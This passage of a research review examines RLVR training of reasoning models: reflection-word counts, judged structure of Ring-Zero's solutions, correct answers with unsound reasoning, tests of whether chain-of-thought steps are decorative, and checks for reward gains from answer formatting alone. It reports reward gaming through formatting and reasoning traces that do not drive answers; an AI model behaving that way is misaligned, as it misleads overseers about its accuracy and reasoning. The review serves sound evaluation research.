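Yeo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning significantly improves models trained on the emergent patterns but hardly improves those trained on the constructed ones. The last three columns fit that conclusion, but on MATH-500 the constructed version gained 4.2 points, not much less than the emergent version's 5.3. Because the two sources also used different teacher models, the comparison shows only that chains with all the prescribed parts can be worse training material than chains without a template. It doesn't test a reward for those parts, since the reward was the same throughout.

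In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems and counted the words "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however" as signs of reflection. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but these words did not become noticeably more frequent. Some of them already appeared in the base model's responses, and a common pretraining dataset contains web forum discussions where people similarly question and correct each other.

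Xin and colleagues counted a broader list of words, including "but", "since" and "step", and these did become more frequent under their format and length reward, especially on hard problems. However, some responses kept changing approach or repeating the same failed equation, so a higher count is again not a reliable sign of better reasoning.

### Ring-Zero's structure and how it was measured

Larger models may need less explicit reward to structure their reasoning. Tang and colleagues report that their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to organise its reasoning and check its results, but their 1-trillion-parameter model did both without one. The larger model wrote numbered steps with headings, compared several approaches and substituted its answers back into the problem.

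The evidence for this difference is a set of examples, with no counts of how often each model showed the behaviour. Both models also received the format reward for think and answer tags, so even the larger one was rewarded for some structure. That reward did not depend on numbered steps. These probably came from the pretraining data and became more common because they accompanied correct answers.

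Tang and colleagues also measured the quality of the larger model's reasoning in three ways. To measure comprehensibility, they had a judge model compare two solutions to the same AIME problem and pick the one that was easier to follow. They instructed it to consider whether each step follows from the last, whether the reasons are explicit and whether any claims are invented. Over 90 problems, the judge picked Ring-Zero's solutions clearly more often than those of each of four other models.

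The GPT-4o case makes this result hard to interpret. The judge was instructed to prefer a solution that is "clearer, better structured, or more reliable", so a response can win on headings alone. Randomizing the order of the two solutions removes one known bias, but Tang and colleagues do not name the judge or compare its choices with those of human readers.

The second measure, reproducibility, is how much a weaker model learns from the solutions. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4 after fine-tuning on 100,000 Ring-Zero solutions, compared with 72.6 after training on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. For Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were 74.5 and 70.0. This measure avoids the risk that headings bias a judge, but Ring-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 differ in accuracy and in the problems they solved, so the gain may have little to do with structure.

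Efficiency, the third measure, is the number of tokens in correct solutions. On AIME problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. Its training aimed for short solutions, since it learned partly from its own shortest correct ones. The measure also leaves out every problem that any of the models failed.

None of the three measures checks whether the steps are valid, and one of the paper's showcase solutions has an easily missed gap in its reasoning. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of the largest elements of eight sets. The solution divides the numbers from 1 to 250 into blocks. Its rule is that blocks in more sets get smaller numbers, with ties broken by size, but it then places a block in four sets before one in six. Its answer, 499, is correct, but following the stated rule would give 518.

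### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

Such cases are common on hard problems. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human reviewers checked the reasoning behind answers to 146 olympiad-type problems. The answers were correct for 117 problems, but only 49.6% of those had sound reasoning. The rate varied between groups of problems:

| Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
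|---|---|---|
| 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| 31 | 13 | 0% |
| 56 | 52 | 57.7% |

An olympiad answer is often a single number, and a model can find it without a proof by testing small cases or guessing a pattern. A correct answer found this way earns the full accuracy reward.

During training, correct answers to harder problems can also come with worse reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning in responses with correct answers. Scores were lower on problems the model had rarely solved before training, and they stayed low throughout training on the problems it failed to learn. When a model seldom gets the right answer, a larger share of its correct answers may be lucky, and GRPO gives those rare correct answers the largest advantages.

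Process rewards seem to change the kinds of errors a model makes more than they reduce the number. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on GSM8K with process rewards alone often produced contradictory reasoning, although individual steps looked plausible. With outcome rewards alone, it made more derivation and arithmetic mistakes. Combining the two rewards led to fewer catastrophic errors. GPT-4o classified the errors, so these differences depend on how accurately it labelled them.

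Accuracy rewards can improve reasoning too. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on questions about probabilities. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards generally reduced errors in derivation, copying and arithmetic more than supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning did. Checking the answer also checks most of the steps in a task where a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer.

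Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a model instead. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. They planted mistakes in reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Early and late checkpoints differed clearly only at the final answer token. This suggests that training did not make the model better at recognising mistakes, but accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little improvement to detect.

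### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

A sound chain of thought may have no influence on the answer. To test this, researchers alter a step and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of someone with 5 apples who buys 3 more. In the altered step, she buys 7 and has 12. The model can ignore the change and answer 8, correct the mistake and answer 8, or carry it forward and answer 12.

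Only the last outcome changes the answer, but the second also shows that the model used the altered text. A test that counts only unchanged answers would therefore misclassify careful checking as reasoning the model didn't use. The paper's title states its conclusion that task difficulty affects whether the reasoning influences the answer, which makes sense if a model can answer easy questions without it.

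*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies the same idea to one step at a time. It adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step, cuts the reasoning off there and prompts for the final answer. If the change hardly affects the answer, the step counts as decorative. The method tests each step both with the earlier steps intact and with them altered too, because intact earlier steps can hide the effect of the step being tested.

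*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced steps that its detector had flagged with steps of the same length from other problems. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The flagged steps affected accuracy less than the others, but even replacing random steps had little effect.

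Redundancy is one reason for such small effects. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that a model could often recover the right answer from the remaining steps even after an important one was removed. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the removed step was useless.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mostly follows any explicit statement of the answer, such as one in the closing sentence. Altering that statement changes the final answer even if the model worked through every step while writing the chain. A fair test has to remove or control for such statements.

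*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds a test that leaves the reasoning unchanged, in which a second model reads the question and the reasoning and predicts the answer. A correct prediction shows that the reasoning supports the answer, provided that the second model can't solve the question alone and the reasoning doesn't simply state the result. Training on outcomes did not guarantee that reasoning would pass such tests.

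Most of these studies concern models trained with accuracy rewards, so they provide little direct evidence about rewards for structure. But a format or length reward does no more to shape the content of the steps than an accuracy reward does.

### Tests that expose a gap

The simplest precaution is to plot each reward separately. In the small GSM8K experiment, the combined reward rose from 0.381 to 0.570. The format reward had a weight of 30% but accounted for 71% of the increase. Someone who saw only the combined reward could have attributed most of the increase to better mathematics.

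A second answer extractor shows whether a score depends on how the program reads the response. In the same experiment, three rules and a model judge read the same 500 responses from the untrained model:

| Rule | Share counted as correct |
|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 38.4% |
| Last number in the response | 26.6% |
| Number inside the answer tags | 9.2% |
| Model judge that identifies the final answer | 28.0% |

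Training could raise the score under the third rule from 9% to about 28% just by teaching the model to use the tags. If accuracy rises under one rule and stays flat under the others, the model has probably learned to format its answers for that rule's extractor. The equivalent check for a model judge is to reformat the responses, confirm that the answers are unchanged and grade them again.

Accuracy should also be compared on new problems at equal length, because a model that finishes sooner has an advantage under a tight token limit. Xin and colleagues gave all the models they tested themselves 3,000 tokens. They also quote published scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which averaged 32.1% with 3,000 tokens and 63.3% with 8,000. At 3,000 tokens, it scored far below the model trained on format and length (56.8%), but a comparison at that limit alone would hide how much it improves with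 more tokens. Testing at several limits, as Guo and colleagues did for SPO-tree, avoids this problem.
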